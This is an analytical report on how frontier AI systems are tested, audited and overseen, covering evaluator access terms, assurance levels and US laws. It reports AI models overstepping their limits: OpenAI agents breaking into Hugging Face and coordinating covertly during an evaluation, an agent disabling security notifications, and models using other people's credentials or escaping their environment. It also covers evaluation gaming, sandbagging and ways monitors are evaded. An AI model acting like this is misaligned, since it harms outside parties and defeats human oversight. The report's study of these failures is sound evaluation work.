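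| Share of systems that are unsound | After a pass, if the test catches 80% | After a pass, if it catches 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| 5% | 1.1% | 4.2% |
| 20% | 5.0% | 17.4% |

A certificate would look the same whether the system that passed was sound or unsound. Assessors also rarely know what share of the systems they test is unsound, which matters as much as the quality of the test in judging how far to trust a pass.

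A second test helps only if it catches unsound systems that the first one missed. If the two tests are independent and each catches 80% of unsound systems, only 20 of the 500 unsound systems pass both, and the chance that a system with two passes is unsound falls to about 0.2%. If the same 100 unsound systems recognise both tests and pass them, the chance stays at about 1.2%. Adding a different kind of check, such as examining payment logs, is therefore much more useful than repeating a test that a model can recognise.

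A failed test can also be less informative when systems recognize that they are being tested, as OpenAI's study suggests. In the original example, 400 unsound and 475 sound systems fail, so about 46% of the systems that fail are unsound. If sound systems misread the purpose of the test and only 70% of them pass, 2,850 of them fail along with the 400 unsound ones, and about 12% of the systems that fail are unsound.

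### Good scores may not predict effects in the world

A model can do well on every question about a task and still be little help to someone carrying it out. The research group Active Site examined this in a 2025 randomised trial that asked 153 novices to carry out laboratory tasks resembling the steps needed to make a virus from its genetic material. All of them could use the internet, and some could also use language models.

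Four of the 77 people with language models completed the core tasks, as did 5 of the 76 without them. Models of that time did well on written virology questions, so an assessor who had only those scores might have expected the group with models to do much better than the other group.

The trial doesn't rule out that the models helped. So few people finished in either group that it could easily have missed a moderate effect. More people succeeded at growing cells in the group with language models (53 of 77) than in the other group (42 of 76), although that difference could be due to chance. The models also date from mid-2025, and today's are much more capable.

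Test scores can also fail to predict how an AI system affects ordinary work. Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026), in *The Open-Box Fallacy*, cite a field experiment in which AI helped consultants do many tasks faster and better. On one complex management task, however, consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach a correct answer than those without it. A buyer could not have predicted this from the model's performance on similar tasks.

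A test of a hospital's triage assistant can count the urgent cases the software recognises by itself, but the results for patients also depend on whether nurses correct its mistakes. The hospital could compare nurses working with and without the assistant, ideally by assigning shifts at random. This takes longer than testing the software alone, but it measures what happens to patients.

Broader tests are slower and harder to interpret. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, told NPR that moving from testing a model to testing a complete system, and then several agents working together, adds many more sources of variation.

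### Harm can come before release

Certificates usually apply from the day a product goes on sale, but a capable model can do damage while its developer is still testing it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation of their hacking skills. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The attack seemed mainly aimed at finding out how the evaluation's scorer worked.

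Here the test caused the harm it was meant to help prevent, as in the break-ins by Anthropic's models.

Developers also use new models for their own work before releasing them. Infobae describes an OpenAI agent whose user told it not to send messages through Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent took this to include security notifications and switched them off. In its audits, OpenAI also found models that used other people's credentials to finish a task or tried to leave a closed environment to recover lost data.

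A closed simulation, such as AISI's cyber ranges, protects outsiders but gives a model more signs that it is being tested. Open internet access removes some of those signs but lets the model attack real computers. Before running the most dangerous tests, an assessor therefore has to examine the test environment, including which systems the model can reach and who can stop it. Brundage and colleagues also want audits of frontier models to cover use inside the company.

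### Three claims of different strength

People often use "the system passed" to mean one of three quite different things.

| Claim | Example | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The system did not do this under test | The chatbot paid no refund above 50 euros in 3,000 attempts | Complete and accurate test records |
| The system will not do this in use | The chatbot will not overpay next year | Tests that resemble real use, stable conditions and monitoring |
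| The system cannot do this | The chatbot has no way of paying more than 50 euros | A barrier that holds whatever the model does, or a thorough search for the ability |

The claim about how the model behaved in the test is the weakest and the easiest to prove. It remains true even if the model recognised the test, because it describes only what happened. A claim about future use is a forecast, so every way the test might differ from real use makes it less certain.

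The claim that an AI system cannot do something is stronger than the claim that it will not, but it is sometimes easier to establish. If a shop's payment system rejects every refund request above 50 euros, an assessor can check that limit without predicting what the shop's language model will write. The assessor still has to look for ways around the limit, such as two refunds of 40 euros for the same order.

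It is hard to be sure that a model lacks an ability, because nobody can put a barrier around what it knows. A model may fail a test because it lacks the ability, because the tester used a poor prompt, or because it is deliberately underperforming. To justify saying that a model cannot do something, testers need to try hard to get it to do it, including with safeguards switched off and, where possible, with further training.

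Much of the current safety case for frontier models depends on what they can't do. METR focused on GPT-5.6 Sol's capabilities because it thinks the limits of current models' capabilities do more than their behaviour to prevent catastrophic loss of control. It expects behaviour to matter more as models become more capable. Developers will then have to rely more on claims about what models won't do, which are the claims that evaluation awareness weakens most.

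### AVERI's four levels of assurance

An auditor can write a confident report regardless of how much they were allowed to see. Miles Brundage and colleagues propose AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show readers how much confidence an audit of a frontier developer can support. Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) to promote outside audits (The Decoder, *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*).

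| Level | Typical length | Main access | What could still escape notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model through an online interface, with filters on and off; its reasoning; some internal documents | Abilities that are hard to bring out; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some model internals; samples of training data and logs; incident records; interviews with staff in several departments | Problems outside the sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
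| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models, training data and relevant records; authority to examine any system or decision | Deception that also defeats the monitoring; compromised hardware |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records across all computing systems; inspections at short notice; several independent audit teams | Entirely new ways of evading checks |

At AAL-1, auditors largely accept the company's statements about itself. A typical conclusion would describe what the model did under test, for example that the auditors found no evidence in three weeks that it could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack.

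At AAL-2, auditors repeat a sample of the company's tests, which can reveal whether it published only the good results. They also check that the model they examined is the one customers use, and they can look inside it for signs of deliberate underperformance. At AAL-3, they follow major decisions as the company makes them and account for its computing power, so that a large training run would be hard to hide. At AAL-4, auditors assume that the company is trying to deceive them, and they would take hardware samples apart to look for tampering. This level is meant to be strong enough to verify an international agreement.

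AAL-1 costs roughly $300,000–600,000, AAL-2 roughly $1 million or more, and the top two levels roughly several million dollars a year. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as the next goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026, they thought AAL-3 might be ready by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, if serious investment began soon.

METR's access to GPT-5.6 Sol was close to the technical part of AAL-1. METR could use the final model and a version without safeguards, and could read the model's unedited reasoning. This access was enough to expose the cheating. METR says that checking whether future models are merely getting better at avoiding the developer's monitors would require deep access to internal systems, which an ordinary pre-release test doesn't provide.

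The levels deal more directly with deception by a company than with deception by a model. An auditor with full access could confirm that a developer reported every test honestly without knowing why the model behaved well. At AAL-3, Brundage and colleagues still list unknown weaknesses in alignment methods as an uncertainty.

### Authorising a use or explaining the model

Some people conclude that nobody should use AI in sensitive work until researchers can explain how it reaches its answers. A model's behaviour under test may mislead, and such an explanation might show whether the model has a hidden aim or reaches good answers for bad reasons.

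Konrad and colleagues call this demand the "open-box fallacy". They value research on model internals but object to making it the deciding condition. Like Saparning, they want authorities to approve particular uses instead of whole models, require monitoring, and withdraw approval when the evidence changes.

They argue that general permission would be too generous and a general ban too strict if AI systems' abilities are as uneven as the consultants' results suggest. They also point out that hospitals let surgeons operate without a theory of how their brains work. Surgeons have to pass examinations and practise under supervision, and they can be sued or lose their licence.

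Understanding a model also doesn't guarantee control over it. Konrad and colleagues cite a clinical study that found a gap of 53 percentage points between how well researchers could detect hazards in a model's internal activity and how well its answers reflected them. The relevant information was present in the model but often didn't affect its answers.

Verification Coverage, a proposed standard, has six requirements, and a system must meet all of them to get permission. The right-hand column shows how the requirements apply to the hospital's triage assistant.

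| Requirement | What the hospital would need |
|---|---|
| The approved use covers what people really do with the system | Records showing that nurses use it only for adults who walk in |
| Someone can check its outputs | A nurse's review and later diagnoses to compare with its suggestions |
| Monitoring detects failures and changes | A regular count of urgent patients it rated as non-urgent |
| A named party is responsible | A person or department that answers for its use |
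| People affected can challenge a decision | A quick way for patients to ask for another assessment |
| Someone can withdraw permission | A limit on missed urgent cases, and a person who must act on it |

None of this requires anyone to explain the language model, but someone still has to do the monitoring, and existing practice is poor. Konrad and colleagues cite a review of documents for 692 AI medical devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration. The documents for only 62 of the devices (9.0%) included a forward-looking study of how the device would perform after release.

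This weakens their comparison with existing institutions. By their own ratings, medicine, credit, employment, autonomous systems and criminal justice are each weak on at least one of the six requirements. Society already accepts important decisions under rules that might not meet their standard, so adopting that standard would be a considerable change.

Monitoring also finds failures only after they happen. Suppose the hospital sees 50 urgent patients a week and the assistant's rate of missed cases rises from 2% to 6%. After four weeks, staff would expect to find 12 missed cases instead of 4. That is enough to show that the rate has changed, but by then the assistant has missed about eight extra patients. A hospital might accept that risk if the assistant prevents more mistakes than it causes and a nurse reviews every suggestion.

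Withdrawing permission from a model after it causes harm is too late if the harm can't be undone, such as when the model has helped someone release a dangerous virus. Early aviation became safer partly through lessons from crashes, but a columnist at Semafor points out that people who fear losing control of AI think it's too dangerous to learn about AI that way.

Konrad and colleagues accept that examining a model's internals is probably the most direct way to detect a deceptive aim, and is necessary where no other evidence is reliable. Their case is therefore convincing for the triage assistant, whose mistakes people can see, count and usually correct, but much less so for a frontier model that could cause a catastrophe the first time it misbehaves. An assessor of such a model would need strong evidence that it is unable to cause a catastrophe, barriers that hold whatever it does, or a reliable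 way to examine its aims, and researchers don't yet have the last of these.

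## Who evaluates frontier models and on what terms

Developers mostly decide which outsiders may examine an unreleased frontier model. An evaluator that wants to read training records or interview staff must therefore negotiate with the company it will judge. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each announced a programme for "embedded" evaluators, who work inside the company, but the terms are quite different.

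### Public institutes, non-profits and companies

Governments run some evaluators, including the UK's AISI. In November 2024, AISI and its US counterpart, now called CAISI, published their first joint pre-release evaluation, which tested an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* reports that the model completed 36% of apprentice-level cyber tasks and that testers used jailbreaks to get answers its safeguards should have blocked. The US institute tested models under voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.

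Beth Barnes founded the non-profit METR in 2022 after leaving OpenAI, partly because she thought a neutral organisation should develop tests for AI models. It had 20 employees in March 2024, according to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*. In the six months to August 2026 it raised about $71 million in funding commitments, according to METR's *Updates*.

Other evaluators specialise. Apollo Research looks for models that covertly work against their developers, and tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for deception and sabotage. The non-profit Transluce builds tools for analysing AI systems, and SecureBio, another non-profit, works on biological risks. The company Goodfire studies what happens inside models, and Faculty is the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture.

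Evaluators don't need anyone's permission to test a model whose weights are public. METR's *Featured Research* lists evaluations of the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen conducted without any company's involvement.

### Time, model versions and internal records

The investigators of the Hugging Face attack had very little time. OpenAI first planned for them to spend two days on site, but they eventually spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*.

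OpenAI's agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, so the three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents. If each investigator read one item a minute for six eight-hour days, together they would get through about 8,600. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), one of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the AI agents' analysis was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

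A short test can also make a model look less capable than it is. METR had relatively little time to test OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini in 2025, and it expected the models to score higher with more work on drawing out their abilities.

It also matters which version of a model evaluators test. After testing GPT-4 in 2023, METR concluded that a reliable judgement would require experiments on the final version, including further training by the evaluators. For o3, OpenAI gave outside testers early checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, as well as the candidates for launch, according to its answers in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025).

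Evaluators also need a version without safeguards, to find out what a thief could get from the model after stealing its weights.

Internal records and interviews can reveal things that no test of the model would. For a review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2025) used existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. Interviews are especially useful because an evaluator can't ask for a document it doesn't know about. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, says that employees help evaluators find their blind spots (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

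### Publication and redactions

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed days later that evaluators should have "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports.

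Both companies worried that embedded evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators work, and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

Thieves can also target evaluators. METR, a non-profit, disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key for using public models and later probed its systems, although it believes they reached no sensitive information. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes letting researchers see transcripts only from models they have permission to work on. Developers therefore have a reasonable case for some restrictions.

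A trade secret can also be evidence of a risk. Suppose an evaluator finds that a company's monitor misses some attacks because it reads only the first part of a long conversation. The company might call that design confidential and remove the explanation from the report. Unless the report shows that something was removed, readers may think it is complete and not know to ask the company about it.

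In a pilot from 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to OpenAI to test the system it uses to monitor its own agents. Both organisations accepted redactions that they could not independently disclose. The researchers found several new vulnerabilities and gave OpenAI a 61-page report, but the public received only a broad summary, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI says it has fixed all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not checked the fixes.

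An evaluator may also soften a report without being told to. METR and Redwood changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their Hugging Face report in response to OpenAI's comments. They stood by their findings and said that, apart from OpenAI's redactions, nothing important to their conclusions was missing. But they also said they had worried about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this affected how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

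### Payment and the need to be invited back

METR doesn't accept payment for risk assessments, so a developer can't threaten to withhold a fee. But developers do give it access to models and free use of them, and its work would be much harder without either. California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan has heard evaluators say that they have to be careful because they want companies to let them back in, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*.

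Ownership can create a similar conflict. An evaluator that holds shares in a developer loses money if its findings lower the developer's value, and an evaluator that hopes to sell itself to a developer has a reason to please it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined, which is some evidence that it values its independence.

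More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter in September proposing minimum conditions for outside evaluation. They want evaluators to control their findings, disclose conflicts of interest and be protected from retaliation. They also want each developer to give several evaluation groups the same access as its own safety staff.

### METR's proposed terms

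On 14 October, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, allow timely publication of assessments, and be open about redactions and limits on access. In a private interview, an employee can criticise the company without a manager listening. Timely publication matters because a warning about a model is much less useful after the company has replaced it.

In October, METR published a proposal for assessing alignment, which means looking for the worst plausible outcomes of a developer's AI agents. Ideally, evaluators would have about the same access to code and computer systems as an employee studying similar questions. This would include the training code and the company's simulation tools, so evaluators could design their own experiments instead of relying on the company's.

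### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October, along with a three-tier system that it is still developing. Reuters describes the terms.

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed; Anthropic can redact, and evaluators can challenge this publicly |
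| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier |

METR is in the third tier. Six of its employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as the company's risk assessment teams. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with the six as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The six cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture.

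Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about the company's risks, incidents or practices. It can require redactions, but only in narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly question them without revealing the redacted information. These terms are close to what METR had proposed the day before.

The ban on seeing the architecture could still limit what METR can conclude. A new architecture might make a model's reasoning harder for Anthropic's monitors to read. METR could test whether the monitors still work, but if they didn't, it might not be able to explain why or predict whether the next model would have the same problem.

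METR's six-person team can't examine everything. Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to placing permanent inspectors in large banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that the comparison works against Anthropic, because banks get whole teams of examiners, rotating staff and decades of experience. He expects the METR team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents, but he still thinks the arrangement is better than nothing.

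SecureBio, which is in the first tier, has much weaker terms. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August Risk Report, and Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish afterwards. Anthropic is also arranging for Faculty to run model evaluations and hostile tests, and is in talks with Hugging Face. Readers therefore need to know an outside evaluator's tier to interpret its review of an Anthropic model.

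METR has since published reviews of two other parts of the August Risk Report, one on misalignment (20 October) and one on automated AI research (5 November). It calls both external reviews, as it did similar reviews before the new arrangement, so they don't clearly show what employee-like access adds. Its review of the previous report's section on automated research shows the limits of the older approach. Anthropic had relied heavily on unpublished evidence, and METR did not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026).

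### OpenAI's dismissal of three employees

Around the beginning of October, while negotiating with evaluators, OpenAI fired three employees who worked on safety: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR and Redwood during the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it.

In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him in person that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He added, "To be clear, talking to METR was my job." He believes the real reason was his warnings that people are losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think.

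Balesni similarly wrote that OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing any of the company's intellectual property. Wang wrote that OpenAI fired her for opening an executive's email. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), she said she had once needed access to the inbox for work and could not get the IT department to remove that access.

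OpenAI said that the three safety researchers it fired had all broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, had done so more than once, and had committed misconduct beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, the company described a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter" that the three had published. It denied firing anyone for raising safety concerns and promised to continue working with outside assessors.

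OpenAI has not published its evidence, so outsiders can't tell who is right. METR declined to comment. The dismissals could make evaluators' work harder even if OpenAI had good reasons for them. The three former employees warned that their colleagues had become afraid to speak, and people who fear for their jobs are likely to tell an evaluator less.

Korbak and Balesni also worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. OpenAI still signed an agreement with METR in November, but for a smaller assessment than METR had proposed.

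### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. It said assessors would get some of the resources its own researchers use, depending on what each evaluation needs. These include model checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with staff.

| Assessor | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
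| Apollo | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether safeguards would detect it | OpenAI selects the models and data, and chooses which staff Apollo can speak to |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Covers only that training run in the first phase |
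| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | Sees only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |

METR can set its own priorities within a reinforcement learning run, which is training that rewards a model for good results, and look for failures that OpenAI's tests missed. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this work would be less extensive than METR had proposed. The two have also provisionally agreed on another test of OpenAI's monitoring.

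Goodfire's role is closer to consulting. It will publish some of what it learns, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, who will use the findings to improve their models. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. If OpenAI also controls the work, ISO/IEC would class it as a first-party assessment.

Apollo has published the most detailed terms. It will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, compared with the ten business days METR had with Claude Opus 5.5. They will examine four claims: that training did not reward models for subversion, that strong tests do not elicit it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it.

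The claim about internal use will be hard to confirm because Apollo will see only a selection of records, and the rest could contain an attempt at subversion.

Apollo also can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that OpenAI switched off a monitor for a weekend. If Apollo finds a gap in the monitor's logs, it can report the gap. If Apollo can't find one and OpenAI refuses to confirm the engineer's account, Apollo can tell readers only that OpenAI refused and how this limits its conclusions. The rule keeps rumours out of the report, but it also gives OpenAI some control over the use of evidence that only its employees can provide.

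The table below compares Apollo's terms with METR's at Anthropic.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people |
| Access | About the same as Anthropic's risk assessment teams | Selected models, training data, records and monitoring systems |
| Conversations with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Only with staff OpenAI has approved, unless Apollo involves OpenAI first |
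| What the company withholds | Customer data, legally privileged information, model architecture | Whatever OpenAI holds back for technical, security or intellectual property reasons |
| Findings | Anthropic has no veto | OpenAI can't remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable |
| Redactions | Narrowly defined; METR can question them publicly | Confidential information, including evidence; Apollo can explain how this affects its conclusions |

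Apollo's terms are better for readers than those of the summer pilot, in which METR and Redwood couldn't independently disclose redactions. But OpenAI has more control over what Apollo sees than Anthropic has over what METR sees, which could limit the problems Apollo is able to find and report.

### Whether OpenAI kept its promises

OpenAI says the assessments support its commitments under the White House Accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Mowshowitz finds this plausible. The accord calls for independent evaluation but doesn't specify how it should work, so a company can meet that commitment in many ways.

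On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access". But Von Arx points out that none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's Slack messages and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. Korbak called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back".

OpenAI's Lama Ahmad replied that assessors get deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI also said that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects its relationships with assessors to deepen.

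The critics have the better argument about Altman's promise, because an ordinary employee doesn't need to involve the company before having a serious conversation with a colleague. Mother Jones goes further and argues that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say on much of what assessors examine. Mother Jones's parent company is suing OpenAI, but Mowshowitz, who is much more positive about the programme, also thinks OpenAI has fallen short. He considers the four assessors credible and welcomes the work because OpenAI allowed it voluntarily.

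### Google, Meta and xAI

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a joint assessment that included Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and unpublished information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then approved which unpublished information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report.

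METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge. METR could study this risk partly because its assessment covered models in internal use and was not tied to a release date. It plans to repeat the assessment periodically.

xAI did not take part in that assessment, although it has given METR access and free use of its models for other work. Google, Meta and xAI have all signed the White House Accord, so they too have agreed to independent evaluation, on terms that they and their evaluators still have to negotiate.

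## Government testing and licensed assessors in the United States

The US federal government tests frontier models before release only if their developers agree. But from 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year, and from 2029, California will ban unregistered firms from selling certain AI audits.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which deals with models that are good at finding and exploiting software flaws, on 2 June 2026. Criminals could use such a model to break into a power company's computers, but the company could also use it to find and repair the flaws first. Anthropic had already given selected partners early access to its Mythos model for this reason, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*.

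The order directs the National Security Agency (NSA), the cybersecurity agency CISA and the standards agency NIST to build a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. After consulting other officials, the NSA's director decides which models are "covered frontier models", according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026). The developer of a covered model may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer and the government choose these partners together.

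The public may have to wait longer than 30 days for a model. If a developer gives the government access on 1 March, trusted partners could have the model by 31 March, but they would then need time to repair their own systems before everyone else got it. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) describes this release to trusted partners as an alternative to immediate public release. The final order gives the government 30 days, down from 90 in a draft.

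A model labeled "covered" has been found to have strong cyber capabilities, so the label is closer to a warning than a certificate. The benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, so a model below the threshold could still be dangerous in other ways, such as by helping someone make a biological weapon.

### What is known about the August framework

The order gave officials until 1 August to design the voluntary framework. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that they met the deadline and describes the tests as assessments of models' offensive cyber capabilities. The White House official who confirmed to CBS News that they had met the deadline gave no details of what the framework contains.

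The framework reportedly exempts open models, whose weights anyone can download. This is a serious gap if an open model has strong cyber capabilities, because its developer can't take it back or add filters after release.

Keeping the test tasks secret makes sense, as it does for other tests, and attackers could also learn from these tasks. But the government could publicly describe the threshold without releasing the tasks, as Anthropic does for its chemical and biological weapons thresholds.

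The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for giving no public definition of a covered model and no criteria for choosing trusted partners. It also objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. Certification schemes usually try to catch such mistakes by having someone who did not run the tests review the evidence.

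The article proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. Federal agencies would make the final decision, and NIST would publish the criteria for trusted partners. These centres don't depend on AI developers for money, and they already have secure buildings and technical staff. But they work under contracts with the Department of Defense, which includes the NSA, so they would be more independent of the developers than of the government.

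### The role of CAISI

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the part of NIST that works with developers on testing. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until the Commerce Department renamed it in June 2025.

CAISI can help developers find problems, but its agreements with them are voluntary, so it can't use them to stop a release. Executive Order 14409 directs NIST to help build the classified benchmark but leaves the decision on each model to the NSA's director. A developer that has worked with CAISI therefore can't claim that the government has certified its model.

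### Whether the voluntary scheme works as a licence

Critics say the federal scheme has become a licence with unpublished requirements. The administration's answer is in the executive order, which rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" requirement, as quoted in Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

The administration is right about the order's wording, because a developer that releases a model without offering it to the government does not break the order.

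A developer may still feel unable to refuse. TechTarget (2026) questions whether the scheme will be voluntary in practice for companies that work with federal agencies or want government contracts. If officials asked such a company to delay a model by another month, no law would require it to agree, but it could lose more by annoying a large customer than by waiting.

The suspension of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and the limited release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 support the critics only to the extent that government pressure caused these restrictions. Companies also restrict models on their own judgement, as Anthropic did when it first gave Mythos only to selected partners. If a company restricted a model for fear of what officials would otherwise do, the scheme worked much like a licence in that case.

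Such a licence would be worse than an ordinary one in some ways. A company applying for an ordinary licence can usually read the requirements, prepare for them and appeal if officials misapply them. Under the order, officials can share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", according to Morrison Foerster. That could help a developer understand a decision, but the public still couldn't check whether officials had treated two companies alike.

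The administration could make its account more convincing by publishing the threshold and showing that companies have declined to take part and kept their government work.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, a board committee and an outside auditor, according to the Associated Press.

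Nobody can enforce the accord in court, so a company that hired no auditor would risk its reputation but not a fine. The accord also doesn't specify what form independent evaluation must take. One company could give its auditor access to training records and staff, while another could offer a few selected documents, and both could claim to have kept their promise.

### New York relies on a state office

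Illinois's frontier AI law closely follows the definitions and thresholds in New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and the strictest duties apply to "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Large developers will have to publish their safety protocols and report incidents to the state within 72 hours.

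A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will oversee the RAISE Act. The office can write rules to implement it, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. It will also assess large developers and publish annual reports, according to Government Technology. Lawmakers removed a requirement that developers hire outside auditors, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The office will therefore depend heavily on what developers report about themselves.

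The state's Attorney General can sue a large developer that fails to file a required report or makes false statements. The penalty is up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

### Illinois requires an annual audit

Illinois added an outside audit to this approach when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. It was the first state to require one, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

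The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* concerns "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

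From 1 January 2028, each large developer must publish and follow a framework for managing these risks. The framework must describe the developer's capability thresholds, safeguards, use of outside assessors and security of its model weights. It must also cover risks from the developer's internal use of its models.

The developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it complies with these and related duties. A company that becomes a large developer later has 90 days before this duty applies. The auditor needs proven competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety, but doesn't need a state licence. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither can have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result.

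The developer must give the auditor all the material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of its published documents. To protect secrets, the developer can require auditors to read documents on its premises and can limit their notes. An auditor who can't copy anything may find it hard to compare hundreds of test records, even if the developer provides every one.

The audit report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, describe any important failures and assess the developer's internal controls. It must also explain the auditor's methods and conflicts of interest. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. The Act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish.

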